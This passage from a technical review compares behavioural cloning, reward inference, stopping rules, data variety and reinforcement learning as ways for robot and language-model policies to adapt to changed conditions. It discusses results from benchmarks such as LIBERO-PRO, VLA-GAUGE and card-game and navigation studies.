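| Inferred reward, neural network | 83.7% |
| Cloning, neural network | 73.1% |
| Inferred reward, linear in the patient's details | 45.2% |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on the form of the reward. When the link between the patient's details and the weights was too simple, reward inference did far worse than cloning. The lead in the first row is also hard to interpret, because the network that produced the weights was much bigger than the clone's. Its layers had between 5,000 and 20,000 units, while the clone's largest had 625. The test patients came from the same records as the training patients, so the results are evidence about new individuals but not about, for example, a hospital with different drugs. Nobody knows the doctors' true reward, so the test measures agreement with the doctors, not whether patients would have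 done better.

### A learner with a different body

When a robot imitates a person, their dynamics differ from the start. Chen and colleagues use the person's dynamics to work out what she would do in a new situation, and the robot's dynamics to work out how it can match her behaviour as closely as possible.

Many behaviours would match the demonstrator's feature totals, and Chen and colleagues treat the choice among them as a game. An adversary picks the matching behaviour that gives the learner the largest loss, and the learner picks the policy that minimises this worst-case loss. If the demonstrator's real behaviour is among those that match, the learner's expected loss is no larger than the value of the game. The approach is meant to avoid optimistic guesses about what the demonstrations don't show.

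The tests used a simulated 9 × 9 grid, with 100 demonstrations for training and 100 for testing. In one test, the demonstrator always moved as intended, while the learner did so only 50% to 90% of the time. In another, between 20 and 60 obstacles blocked the learner but not the demonstrator. The learner's loss was its average distance from where the demonstrator would have been. In both tests, the adversarial method had a lower loss than maximum margin planning, an older way of inferring a reward.

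That comparison shows which of two reward-based methods copes better with a different body. Chen and colleagues didn't include a clone, so it doesn't show how either method compares with one. They did compare their method with directly fitted predictors on another task, panning a camera at basketball games as a human operator would. A regression that also received the camera's previous position followed the operator well at first but then drifted away. The adversarial method was more accurate than the regressions. But the learner controlled the same kind of camera as the operator, so the test provides little evidence about transfer between bodies.

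### Stopping instead of guessing

Inferring a reward is an attempt to act well after conditions change. A policy can also be trained to recognise when its demonstrations no longer show what to do, and to stop. Pomerleau's reliability estimates for ALVINN served a similar purpose, but without any guarantee. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) provides a guarantee that holds however much the dynamics change.

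Goel and colleagues' learner needs demonstrations from the training environment that record both situations and actions, and recordings of the same expert in the new environment that show only the situations she passed through. They give the example of a company that has full steering data from its own cars in one city but only dashcam footage from another. The learner doesn't need a reward, features or a model of the dynamics.

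Its output is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, and it has to meet two requirements for a small number ε chosen in advance:

- In the training environment, the policy stops early in at most a share ε of runs.
- In the new environment, the cost it runs up before stopping exceeds the expert's cost over the same period by at most ε on average.

Without the first requirement, a policy that never started would be acceptable. Without the second, one that never stopped would be.

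For deterministic policies, the method keeps every candidate policy that agrees with all the recorded actions. It picks one of these to act and a few others as *validators*. It stops at the first step where a validator would choose a different action from the acting policy. Such a disagreement means that the demonstrations allow more than one action in that situation.

The validators have to catch a mistake even though the program doesn't know which candidate is the expert. Suppose it draws 19 validators and one rival at random from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the rival is the first of the 20 to disagree with the acting policy is at most 1 in 20. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to turn this into a way of drawing validators that works against every rival. The program checks the validators using the recordings from the new environment. The number of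 validators depends only on the accuracy required, not on the length of the task or the number of candidates.

If the total cost of a run is capped, the number of recordings of each kind grows as log|Π|/ε², where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies. With a million candidates and ε at 5%, that is about 5,500 recordings, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. Halving ε requires four times as many. When the expert's choices are partly random, the learner can need more, sometimes at least 1/ε³ labelled recordings.

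The first requirement limits how often the policy stops in the training environment, but not in the new one. If the situations the expert meets in the new environment never occurred in training, the demonstrations contain no information about the right actions there, and the policy may have to stop on every run. The cost also includes only what happens before the stop. That is reasonable if a person can take over or the car can pull in safely, but stopping on a motorway without a hard shoulder may cause an accident.

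The commuter's program can react to the closed bridge only if the closure shows up in its input. If the camera sees a "road closed" sign that never appeared in the log, some candidates will turn left and others won't, so the program can stop. If she heard about the closure on the radio and the junction looks as it always does, every candidate that fits the log still turns left, so no validator disagrees and the car drives on to the bridge. The basic guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the expert follows the same rule from situations to actions in both environments. Goel and colleagues extend it to experts whose rule differs, but the guarantee weakens as the difference grows.

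## How far do larger and more varied demonstrations help?

The commuter's program fails at the closed bridge because its log covers one driver, one route and one set of open roads. A fleet of taxis could record far more destinations and closures, and the policy could receive both as inputs. If a particular combination of destination and closures came up on one trip in 1,200, a thousand taxis each making 20 trips a day would record it about 17 times a day. Cloning could then copy the right turn for that combination without any information about why it is right.

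A larger and more varied set of demonstrations is the best reply to the case against cloning. The set doesn't need to cover every possible context, because a network can interpolate. It can produce a suitable action for a context between the recorded ones. If a driver starts braking 30 metres before a junction when the van is empty and 50 metres before it when the van is full, a policy that receives the load as an input will probably start at about 40 metres when the van is half full.

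A larger and more varied set of demonstrations helps a policy adapt to changed context only if the demonstrations vary in the right ways and the policy uses the input that describes the context. Most of the recent evidence on both conditions comes from robot arms.

### Describing the task to the policy

A policy that does more than one task needs a description of the task as an extra input, but the training objective otherwise stays the same. The description usually takes one of these forms:

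- An *instruction*, such as "put the mug on the tray". Somebody has to write one for each recording. In a vision-language-action model, the network that reads it has already learned from large collections of text and images, so it may cope with words that no robot recording contained.
- A *goal image*, which shows how the scene should look at the end. Nobody has to write anything, because the last image of any recording can serve as the goal for every step before it. But an image also fixes details that don't matter, such as the position of every other cup.
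- An *example*, which is a recording of somebody doing the task once. During training, the policy receives one recording of a task and predicts the actions in another recording of the same task. In use, it has to work out which features of the example matter.

With any of these inputs, one policy can serve many goals, but it can still fail on new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a robot's recordings contain many instructions to pick up a bowl and many to push a mug, but none to push a bowl or pick up a mug. The rules "follow the verb" and "pick up bowls and push mugs" both fit all the recordings. A policy that learned the second rule will pick up the bowl when asked to push it.

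Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, call this noun lock-in and explain why more recordings of the same kind don't remove it. The verb helps a policy only to the extent that it adds information about the action beyond what the noun provides. If each noun always comes with the same verb, the verb adds no information, however many recordings there are. If 5% of the bowl recordings showed a push, the verb would add about 0.29 bits per bowl recording, and a policy that ignored it would fit the data measurably worse.

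### New rooms and new objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) examines the effect of variety, using over 40,000 demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. In one of the two main tasks, the robot pours water from a bottle into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward.

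To test how well policies handle new objects, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in a single room. They trained policies on between 1 and 32 of these objects, using different shares of the demonstrations, and tried each policy five times on each of 8 new objects. Testers gave up to 3 points for each step of the task, and a policy's score was the share of possible points it earned. Scores exceeded 0.8 on both tasks with 8 training objects, and 0.9 with 32.

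They then repeated the experiment with one object and 32 environments. Scores in new environments kept rising with the number of training environments, even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping, and policies trained on half of the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them. New environments were harder than new objects, in that adding a few training environments raised the score less than adding a few objects did. Scores roughly followed a power law in both the number of objects and the number of environments, a curve on which each doubling has the same proportional effect.

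These results led to a recipe of 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, 1,600 in all, with a different object in each environment. Four people followed a similar recipe for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. They collected the data in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90% of the time in 8 new environments with new objects.

This is strong evidence that varied demonstrations make a policy rely less on cues such as the commuter's red awning. If the room changes between sets of recordings while the task stays the same, a policy can't predict the action well from the wallpaper. But each policy in the study did only one task, so none needed an instruction. The researchers didn't test new tasks because they expected this to require data from thousands of tasks.

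*π0.5* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model intended to generalise much more broadly, including to tasks with several stages in new homes. The experiments used mock homes for repeatable comparisons and three real homes for the final evaluation, all absent from the training data. Other groups now routinely test the model.

One of these tests supports the view that broad training helps with changes of appearance. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared π0.5 with ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), a smaller policy without prior training, on 28 simulated tasks, 16 for one robot arm and 12 for a pair of arms. Both policies learned from 100 demonstrations per task, which planning programs had generated without variation in appearance. The researchers then changed features such as colour, texture, lighting and camera position, and ran 200 trials for each combination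 of task and change.

Changes of this kind lowered ACT's success by 28.6% on average with one arm and 29.1% with two. π0.5's success fell by 7.7% and 9.9%. Morgan and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from π0.5's earlier training on images and text and from its larger image network, which has about 400 million adjustable numbers compared with 11 million in ACT's. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

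π0.5 was more robust than ACT but succeeded less often on the unchanged tasks. It succeeded in 21.2% of one-arm trials and 12.6% of two-arm trials, compared with 29.2% and 44.5% for ACT. Morgan and colleagues suggest that ACT may have fitted these particular tasks more closely, or that π0.5, the larger model, needed more demonstrations. The training settings also differed.

### New wording

On the same benchmark, rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered π0.5's success by 19.2 with one arm and 24.0 with two, while ACT's fell by 0.3 and 0.6.

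These figures appear to be percentage points, and the averages include only the tasks on which a policy succeeded at least 10% of the time before the change. For π0.5 with two arms, Morgan and colleagues also give a relative loss of 63.6%, averaged over all the two-arm tasks. The two figures are compatible, since a fall in success rate from 38% to 14%, for instance, is a loss of 24 points, or 63% of the original rate.

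ACT's success hardly changed when the instruction was reworded, but the same was true when the instruction was missing, consisted of random words, or belonged to a different task. Morgan and colleagues conclude that ACT probably does not use the instruction. If so, it must be identifying the task from the scene. This works only if each scene goes with one task, so a user could not get the policy to do a different task in the same scene.

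Giving π0.5 an instruction from a different task lowered its relative success on the original task by 87.8%, but a robot that obeyed the new instruction would also fail the original task. Only the loss from rewording the original instruction is clearly a fault, because the correct action stayed the same.

### New tasks in familiar scenes

LIBERO-PRO, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to the commuter's problem because its changes to the tasks also change which action is correct. It modifies LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which Pan and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning π₀. In one modification, objects swap places while the instruction stays the same. In another, the instruction names a different object in the same scene. A policy that repeats the movements in its demonstrations fails in both cases.

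In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO-PRO to compare several models, including their own, which is described later in this section. The table shows each model's average success rate, in per cent, across LIBERO-PRO's four groups of tasks.

| | Objects swapped | Different object named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 |
| π₀ | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| LangForce | 7 | 21 |
| APT | 27 | 28 |

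In Pan and colleagues' experiments, π₀ had succeeded in 82% to 97% of trials on groups of ordinary LIBERO tasks. The training runs were different, but that can't explain a fall to zero. LangForce, a method that strengthens the link between instructions and actions, did better than π0.5 when the instruction named a different object but worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relied too heavily on the words and too little on the image.

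A third benchmark, *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), tests several abilities separately. It evaluated 12 vision-language-action models on 270 tasks, with 50 runs each. About half of the tasks were new but followed the same general patterns as LIBERO's training data, while the others had new kinds of objects, layouts, instructions or task structures. The table shows success rates in per cent for π0.5 and the average of all 12 models.

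| | π0.5, familiar patterns | π0.5, new patterns | Average, familiar patterns | Average, new patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising objects | 71.3 | 49.1 | 45.0 | 8.3 |
| Understanding instructions | 67.0 | 42.7 | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Everyday knowledge | 67.8 | 46.4 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Spatial relations | 47.9 | 47.1 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| Choosing and ordering skills | 75.4 | 65.6 | 34.7 | 8.4 |
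| Combining several skills | 55.4 | 22.0 | 28.1 | 2.8 |

On the new patterns, π0.5 averaged 45.5% over the six abilities, while the other 11 models averaged 3.7%. This is the strongest support here for the view that broad training helps with more than appearance. Xiao and colleagues suggest that π0.5's varied training data may explain its lead, though its design also differs from the others. Size does not explain the lead, because π0.5 has 3 billion parameters and beat five models with 7 to 9 billion.

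New combinations of skills were still the hardest part for π0.5, and 9 of the 12 models never succeeded on them. Good scores on familiar tasks did not reliably predict good scores here. SimpleVLA-RL had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but scored 8.0% overall in this test.

The absolute scores probably understate what the models can do. Xiao and colleagues stopped each run after 1.1 times the average number of steps people needed, so a robot that worked correctly but slowly counted as a failure. The comparison between familiar and new patterns is more informative, although new tasks may also be harder in other ways.

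Xu and colleagues provide a cleaner test of combination, using real robots and objects that had all appeared in training. The two tasks were to put items in a storage box and close it, and to put an item on a container such as a plate. π0.5 and APT each succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task, and both did well when a person gave the two instructions one after the other. When a single long instruction described both tasks, APT still performed well, but π0.5 nearly always failed. It typically tried to put everything in the box and never started the second task.

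π0.5 could therefore do both parts and understand both instructions, but it couldn't keep track of them in combination. A separate program that issued one instruction at a time would probably have avoided the problem, much as ALVINN's map program chose the turns for networks that could only follow a road.

### Why a policy can ignore its instruction

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to an imbalance in the recordings. Each recording contains hundreds of images, each paired with its own action, but only one instruction. A ten-second demonstration recorded at 20 images a second, for example, contains 200 image-action pairs. When the scene also reveals the task, a network can fit the recordings well without using the instruction, which is a form of causal confusion.

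They split the policy into two factors to show what the instruction should contribute:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

Here v is the image and ℓ is the instruction. The first factor is how probable each action is given the image alone. The second is how probable the instruction would be if that action were the right one.

Suppose a bowl and a mug are on the table, and the robot reaches for the bowl in most recordings of similar scenes. From the image alone, the policy assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bowl and 0.1 to the mug. The instruction now names the mug. If the policy has learned only a weak connection, treating this instruction as three times as likely when the target is the mug as when it is the bowl, the odds of reaching for the mug rise from 1:9 to 3:9. The robot still reaches for the bowl three times out of four. For it to choose the mug 90% of the time, the factor would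 have to be 81 instead of 3. If each recorded scene came with only one instruction, the policy could not learn this factor from the data.

A large collection can have the same weakness if it consists of separate clusters. Suppose one laboratory records only drawers in a white kitchen, and another records only cups on a wooden table. A policy trained on the combined data can infer the task from the room and ignore the instruction. Adding a third laboratory with its own room and task would make the collection larger and seemingly more varied, but the instruction would still be unnecessary. Recording both tasks in both rooms would help much more, because the room would no longer identify the task.

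Experiments by Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. They fine-tuned π0.5 on real scenes with six objects and three containers, drawn from 100 items, so the same combination seldom appeared twice and the scene did not reveal the target. In a separate test of 50 trials, this ordinary version of π0.5 chose the instructed object 88% of the time. In LIBERO-PRO, where π0.5 had learned from a fixed set of scenes, it succeeded in about 1% of trials when the instruction named another object. The two tests differ in many other ways, and choosing an object is easier than completing a task, but the explanation does predict a difference in that direction.

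### Changing what the recordings teach

Liu and colleagues looked for three kinds of shortcut. In addition to noun lock-in, an object near the camera on the robot's wrist could divert the arm from its target, and a gripper that had closed on nothing could lift anyway. The last happens because in successful demonstrations a lift always follows once the gripper closes. Their method, PerturBot, makes three changes to the training data:

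- It inserts extra objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the robot's path, so that the recorded action stays correct.
- It adds detailed descriptions to the short instructions. "Pick up the mug" might become a sentence about which hand grasps which mug, and where.
- It adds pieces of random movements and failed attempts, each with a new label for what the robot is actually doing. A failed attempt to lift a bowl might contain a valid example of moving the empty gripper left.

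The extra objects resemble the solid patches that Pomerleau added to ALVINN's images, and for both methods random noise was a poor substitute.

The main test ran each policy once on each of 50 new layouts, using a real robot. The margins below give 95% intervals based on variation between layouts.

| | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42% ± 14 |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% ± 14 |
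| Noise and missing inputs | 44% ± 14 |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% ± 12 |
| PerturBot | 84% ± 10 |

Fifty trials are enough to show that PerturBot helped a great deal, but too few to show whether doubling the number of demonstrations helped at all. In a second experiment, which gives a better idea of the effect of quantity, Liu and colleagues trained each version three times on 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations.

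| Demonstrations | Success, ordinary | Success, PerturBot | Lifts after an empty grasp, ordinary | Lifts after an empty grasp, PerturBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 | 30% | 48% | 86% | 46% |
| 250 | 36% | 66% | 84% | 34% |
| 500 | 42% | 84% | 82% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 96% | 80% | 18% |

With ordinary recordings, eight times as many demonstrations raised success by 18 points but barely reduced how often the policy lifted an empty gripper. The number of training steps was the same throughout, so longer training might have increased the benefit of the extra data. Still, the small reduction fits the theory, because recordings in which the gripper holds an object can't teach the policy what to do when the gripper is empty.

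The robot could also avoid distractions by ignoring its wrist camera, so Liu and colleagues checked for this. Without the wrist camera, the policy went for the distracting object in 12% of trials, but it found the instructed object in only 48%. PerturBot went for the distracting object in 20% of trials and the instructed object in 90%. When it had grasped an object securely, it still lifted it 92% of the time.

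The same idea lies behind *GroundFscore*, a measure that does not require the robot to move. It compares a policy's output before and after two kinds of edit. Some edits should leave the action unchanged, such as a reworded instruction, and others should change it by a known amount, such as the name of another object. If R is how much the policy responds to the first kind and S is the share of the required response to the second kind, the score is

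2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its instruction has R = 0 but also S = 0, so it scores 0, as ACT would despite its apparent robustness to language. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcut failures, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. On the language edits, the score rose from 0.24 with ordinary fine-tuning to 0.57 with PerturBot, still far below the maximum of 1.

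PerturBot's real-robot task was limited to picking up an object and putting it in a container, so it tested new combinations of objects but not new verbs. New labels also can't add actions that nobody recorded. For example, if no recording shows the gripper reopening after an empty grasp, the policy can't learn that recovery from new descriptions of the existing recordings.

Xiao and colleagues also added examples for the abilities in which the models were weakest. They created variations of 21 of the tasks on which all 12 models had failed completely, by moving objects, rewriting instructions and combining skills. After training on about 5,200 demonstrations of the original and new versions, π0.5 scored 72.4 points higher on six other tasks that had been just as hard. Six tasks is a very small sample, but the result suggests that some failures come from gaps in the demonstrations that targeted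 recordings can fill.

### Changing the order of training

APT (action expert pretraining) uses the same recordings in a different order. In many vision-language-action models, a network already trained on images and text passes information to a new network, the action expert, which produces the movements. According to Xu and colleagues, the untrained action expert quickly learns to rely on the image, and its early errors also damage the other network's ability to process language.

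Training therefore has two stages. In the first, the action expert learns to predict movements from images without any instruction, which corresponds to the factor π(a | v). The vision-language network stays fixed during this stage. The second stage adds new layers and the instruction, and trains the whole policy. By then the action expert can control the robot, so the policy can mainly learn how the instruction should affect its movements.

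In a simulated pick-and-place test, Xu and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without the first stage. Adding that stage raised success from 56% to 84% with new objects, from 66% to 92% with new containers, and from 34% to 58% with new objects in new surroundings. This is good evidence that the training order itself helps, since the design was otherwise the same.

The real-robot comparison was with π0.5, which protects the vision-language network differently, by preventing the action expert's errors from changing it. Both models received 30 demonstrations for each task. The table gives the numbers of successes and trials.

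| | π0.5 | APT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar objects | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| New objects | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| New objects and containers | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| New objects, containers and surroundings | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Xu and colleagues give no error bars. Over the 80 trials that involved something new, π0.5 succeeded 45% of the time and APT 76%. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for this 31-point difference would be roughly plus or minus 14 points. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain, and it may not come from training order alone because the models differ in other ways too. In a harder test with closely packed objects, two of the four conditions had only ten trials each.

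Even with two-stage training, APT succeeded in only about 28% of the LIBERO-PRO trials in which the instruction named a different object. That is a large improvement on π0.5's 1%, but still too low to rely on the robot to follow a new instruction.

In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) also divide training into stages, but they do so to make policies robust to corrupted inputs. The policies train first on recordings with increasingly corrupted text and images, then on clean recordings to regain precision. For π₀, they report gains of up to 16.5% under the kinds of corruption used in training and 5.6% under other kinds. For OpenVLA, the gains were 12.6% and 7.8%. Robustness carried over only partly to new kinds of corruption, as one would expect if the policies mostly interpolate between the conditions they have seen.

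### Several changes at once, and changed dynamics

Most benchmarks change one thing at a time, including LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 benchmark with 10,030 altered tasks. In a real kitchen, the light, the objects and the position of the camera may all be different on the same day. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured how much of its normal performance each of their 12 models kept under combinations of changes:

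| Changes | Average share kept | π0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting position of the robot, random errors in its movements | 16.5% | 43.0% |
| Four changes to object size, movement, image and camera | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| Eight changes, including light, background and hidden parts of the image | 2.9% | 4.9% |

Xiao and colleagues chose these combinations because they lowered the performance of two of the best models the most without reducing both to zero, so the conditions are not typical. The decline also doesn't prove that the changes interact. If eight changes each left a model with 65% of its performance and their effects multiplied, the model would keep about 3% (0.65⁸). Whether or not the changes interact, a model that handles each one tolerably well may still be useless when they occur together.

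Targeted data also improves performance under combined changes. When Xiao and colleagues trained π0.5 on recordings with the four changes in the second row, it gained 31.8 points on 11 other tasks under the same changes. It gained only 10.9 points when trained on LIBERO-Plus data, in which changes occur one at a time, although that set contained more successful demonstrations.

In the single-change tests, changes affecting control hurt performance much more than changes in appearance. Under different levels of diffuse light, π0.5 and another strong model kept between 92% and 103% of their normal performance on average. Random errors in the robot's movements reduced this to as little as 30%, and some changes to its starting position reduced it to 14%. The sizes of such different changes can't be compared directly, but the results suggest that a policy's tolerance of new lighting is a poor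 guide to how it copes when its commands have unexpected effects.

In the first section's terms, movement errors are a change in the dynamics, while a new starting position leads to unfamiliar states. Varied starting positions also reduced π0.5's success with two arms by an average of 51.4% in the tests by Morgan and colleagues. Those tests included some larger and smaller objects, but the simulator did not fully capture the effects of uncertain friction or materials that bend. The evidence that larger collections help with changed dynamics is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they help with changed appearance.

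Progress may also be slower because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an image can show an object's shape while its mass and friction remain uncertain. A thousand recordings of full and empty boxes won't teach a policy how hard to lift if the boxes look the same, because it has no input that distinguishes them. A small push can reveal how a box responds, so a policy with touch sensors or a memory of recent movements could in principle adjust. But demonstrators who already know which boxes are heavy have no reason to test them, so their recordings won't show the policy how to find out.

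## Does practice by trial and error after cloning improve adaptation?

Another way to fill gaps in the demonstrations is to let the policy try things and reward what works. Researchers have compared this with cloning most closely in language models, where attempts are easy to run and a program can often check the answer.

### Language models as cloned policies

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers take a model that has already learned from a large collection of text and train it to reproduce written answers to sample questions. This is behavioural cloning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, spell out the correspondence: the state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics simply add that token to the text. Training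 maximises

Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the question and yₜ is the t-th token of the demonstrated answer. This is the same sum as for the commuter's turns, and Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, accordingly describe the standard method as "vanilla behavior cloning". The demonstrator can be a person or another language model. Errors can still compound, because a wrong step in a calculation becomes part of the text from which the model continues.

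In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. One common version has the model answer each question several times and compares each score with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 2 out of 8 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers it for those in the wrong answers. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

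The policy therefore trains on states it reaches itself, as in DAgger, but no expert has to label the right action in each one. A correct answer earns the full reward even if no demonstrator would have worked it out that way.

### A card game and a walk through New York

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning helps a model follow a changed rule. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, some supervised fine-tuning. They then continued with either more fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

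In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The instructions included the rule each time. With a king, a 9, a 3 and a 2, for example, 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 is correct under the training rule, but the test rule requires a different expression, such as (13 − 9) × 3 × 2.

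In the navigation task, the model followed written directions along real streets. During training, it turned by compass direction, such as "northeast". In the test, it had to use commands such as "left" and "slightly right" instead.

Both tasks had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, Chu and colleagues also tested changes of appearance while the rules stayed the same. They trained the model on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on New York routes and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. The table gives results under the changed conditions, in per cent. For navigation under new commands, the figures are the share of individual steps that were correct.

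| | Starting model | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards, new values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, new values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, new commands, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, new commands, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

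Reinforcement learning did better than further cloning in every comparison, and further cloning made the model worse than it was at the start. But the model trained with reinforcement learning still failed on about 85% of the card hands with new values. In the image version of the navigation task, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes with the new commands. The 77.8% in the last row is 14 of only 18 routes.

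The largest difference was in text navigation, mostly because cloning destroyed an ability the model already had. The starting model got 80.8% of the steps right with the new commands, and practice raised that by 11 percentage points.

The model also got a lot of help from the rewards. In the card game, it could try each hand up to five times, and a program checked each attempt and reported whether the answer was wrong. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, practice improved success with the new card values by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points when they allowed ten. In the navigation task, the model earned a reward for each correct action, so whoever set up the reward had to know the right action at every point on the route, just as a demonstrator would.

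The results of practice also depended on the cloning that came before it. Without any supervised fine-tuning, the model gave long, rambling answers to the card problems, and the program could not extract anything from them to reward. Too much fine-tuning was also harmful. Cloning had reduced one navigation model to less than 1% accuracy with the new commands, and when Chu and colleagues started practice from that model, it did not regain the lost ability.

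They also fine-tuned a model on card-game transcripts that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but its performance with the new values still declined. They took this as evidence that supervised fine-tuning itself causes memorisation, rather than the data. Several later studies dispute that conclusion.

### Instructions that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and offered an explanation. If the instructions in every training example say that a king counts as 10, a model can predict the answers perfectly without using that part of the instructions. The rule never varies, so it doesn't help predict the action, just as the verb doesn't help if every instruction about a bowl says to pick it up.

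Lin and colleagues tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. They trained a model with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told it to use numbers instead, and it scored zero. When they gave it the same new instructions but secretly scored it by the old commands, it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could solve the puzzles but ignored the new names for the moves.

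They therefore varied the instructions during training. In Sokoban, each example used four random words for the four moves and explained which word meant which move. In the card game, the values of the face cards varied between examples. They also tried demonstrations that included written reasoning before each answer. The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models they tested. The card column uses the same change of card values as Chu and colleagues.

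| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, moves renamed with random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, values 11 to 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| Answers, varied instructions | 91 | 84 | 9 | 7 |
| Reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 86 |
| Reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 100 | 40 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 | 80 |

Varied instructions solved the problem of the renamed moves but barely improved results on the original card test. That test also requires arithmetic with values above 10, which the face cards never had in training, and the written reasoning improved results there. With both changes, cloning did better than reinforcement learning in every column.

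This is good evidence against the claim that cloning can only memorise. It is weaker evidence that cloning needs no practice, because the written reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning also performed poorly in some comparisons, reaching only 43% with Llama, the other model, even on familiar Sokoban puzzles.

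Varying the instructions also requires someone to anticipate what may change. The names for the moves in the test were new, but the model had learned from thousands of examples that names can change. It was like Marschak's forecaster who has already seen the tax vary.

### More answers, from a better source

Reinforcement learning usually gives a model many more examples to learn from than cloning does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other sets of problems, in areas such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. Cloning from one correct answer per question did about as well on mathematics but worse on the other problems.

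During reinforcement learning, however, the model had produced eight answers per question. When Hou and colleagues matched the number of correct answers, using about 39,000 demonstrations, cloning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning. When they matched the total number of answers by adding about 98,000 wrong ones, cloning did as well or better. Copying wrong answers may help because many of them contain correct steps.

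The source of the answers also mattered. Cloning worked better on answers from the model that had already practised than on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. The best large set took 90% of its answers from the practised model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and cloning on it beat reinforcement learning. As in the study by Lin and colleagues, the clone could skip the practice because another model had done it. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a 2026 paper on models that handle images and text, also attributes the gap between reinforcement learning and cloning to the data, and proposes filtering the demonstrations.

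### When to stop, and how fast to learn

Whether cloning appears to transfer to other tasks can depend on the length of training. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but it had improved little on some other tests and got worse on others. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on a test of graduate-level science. Scores often fell before they rose, so anyone who stopped early would have concluded that cloning doesn't transfer.

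Longer training did not always help. Training on poor solutions lowered most of the scores, and weaker models gained little or nothing. Sixteen passes at a high, constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment) eventually worsened even performance in mathematics. The eight-pass model was also more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Other experiments found the opposite pattern, perhaps because the tasks were different. According to Yu and colleagues, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that performance under changed conditions first rises and then falls as fine-tuning continues. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports a similar decline, which later reinforcement learning reversed by 99% in one model and 85% in another, with some loss of performance on the original task. The failure to recover in the navigation experiment may therefore be limited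 to extreme cases.

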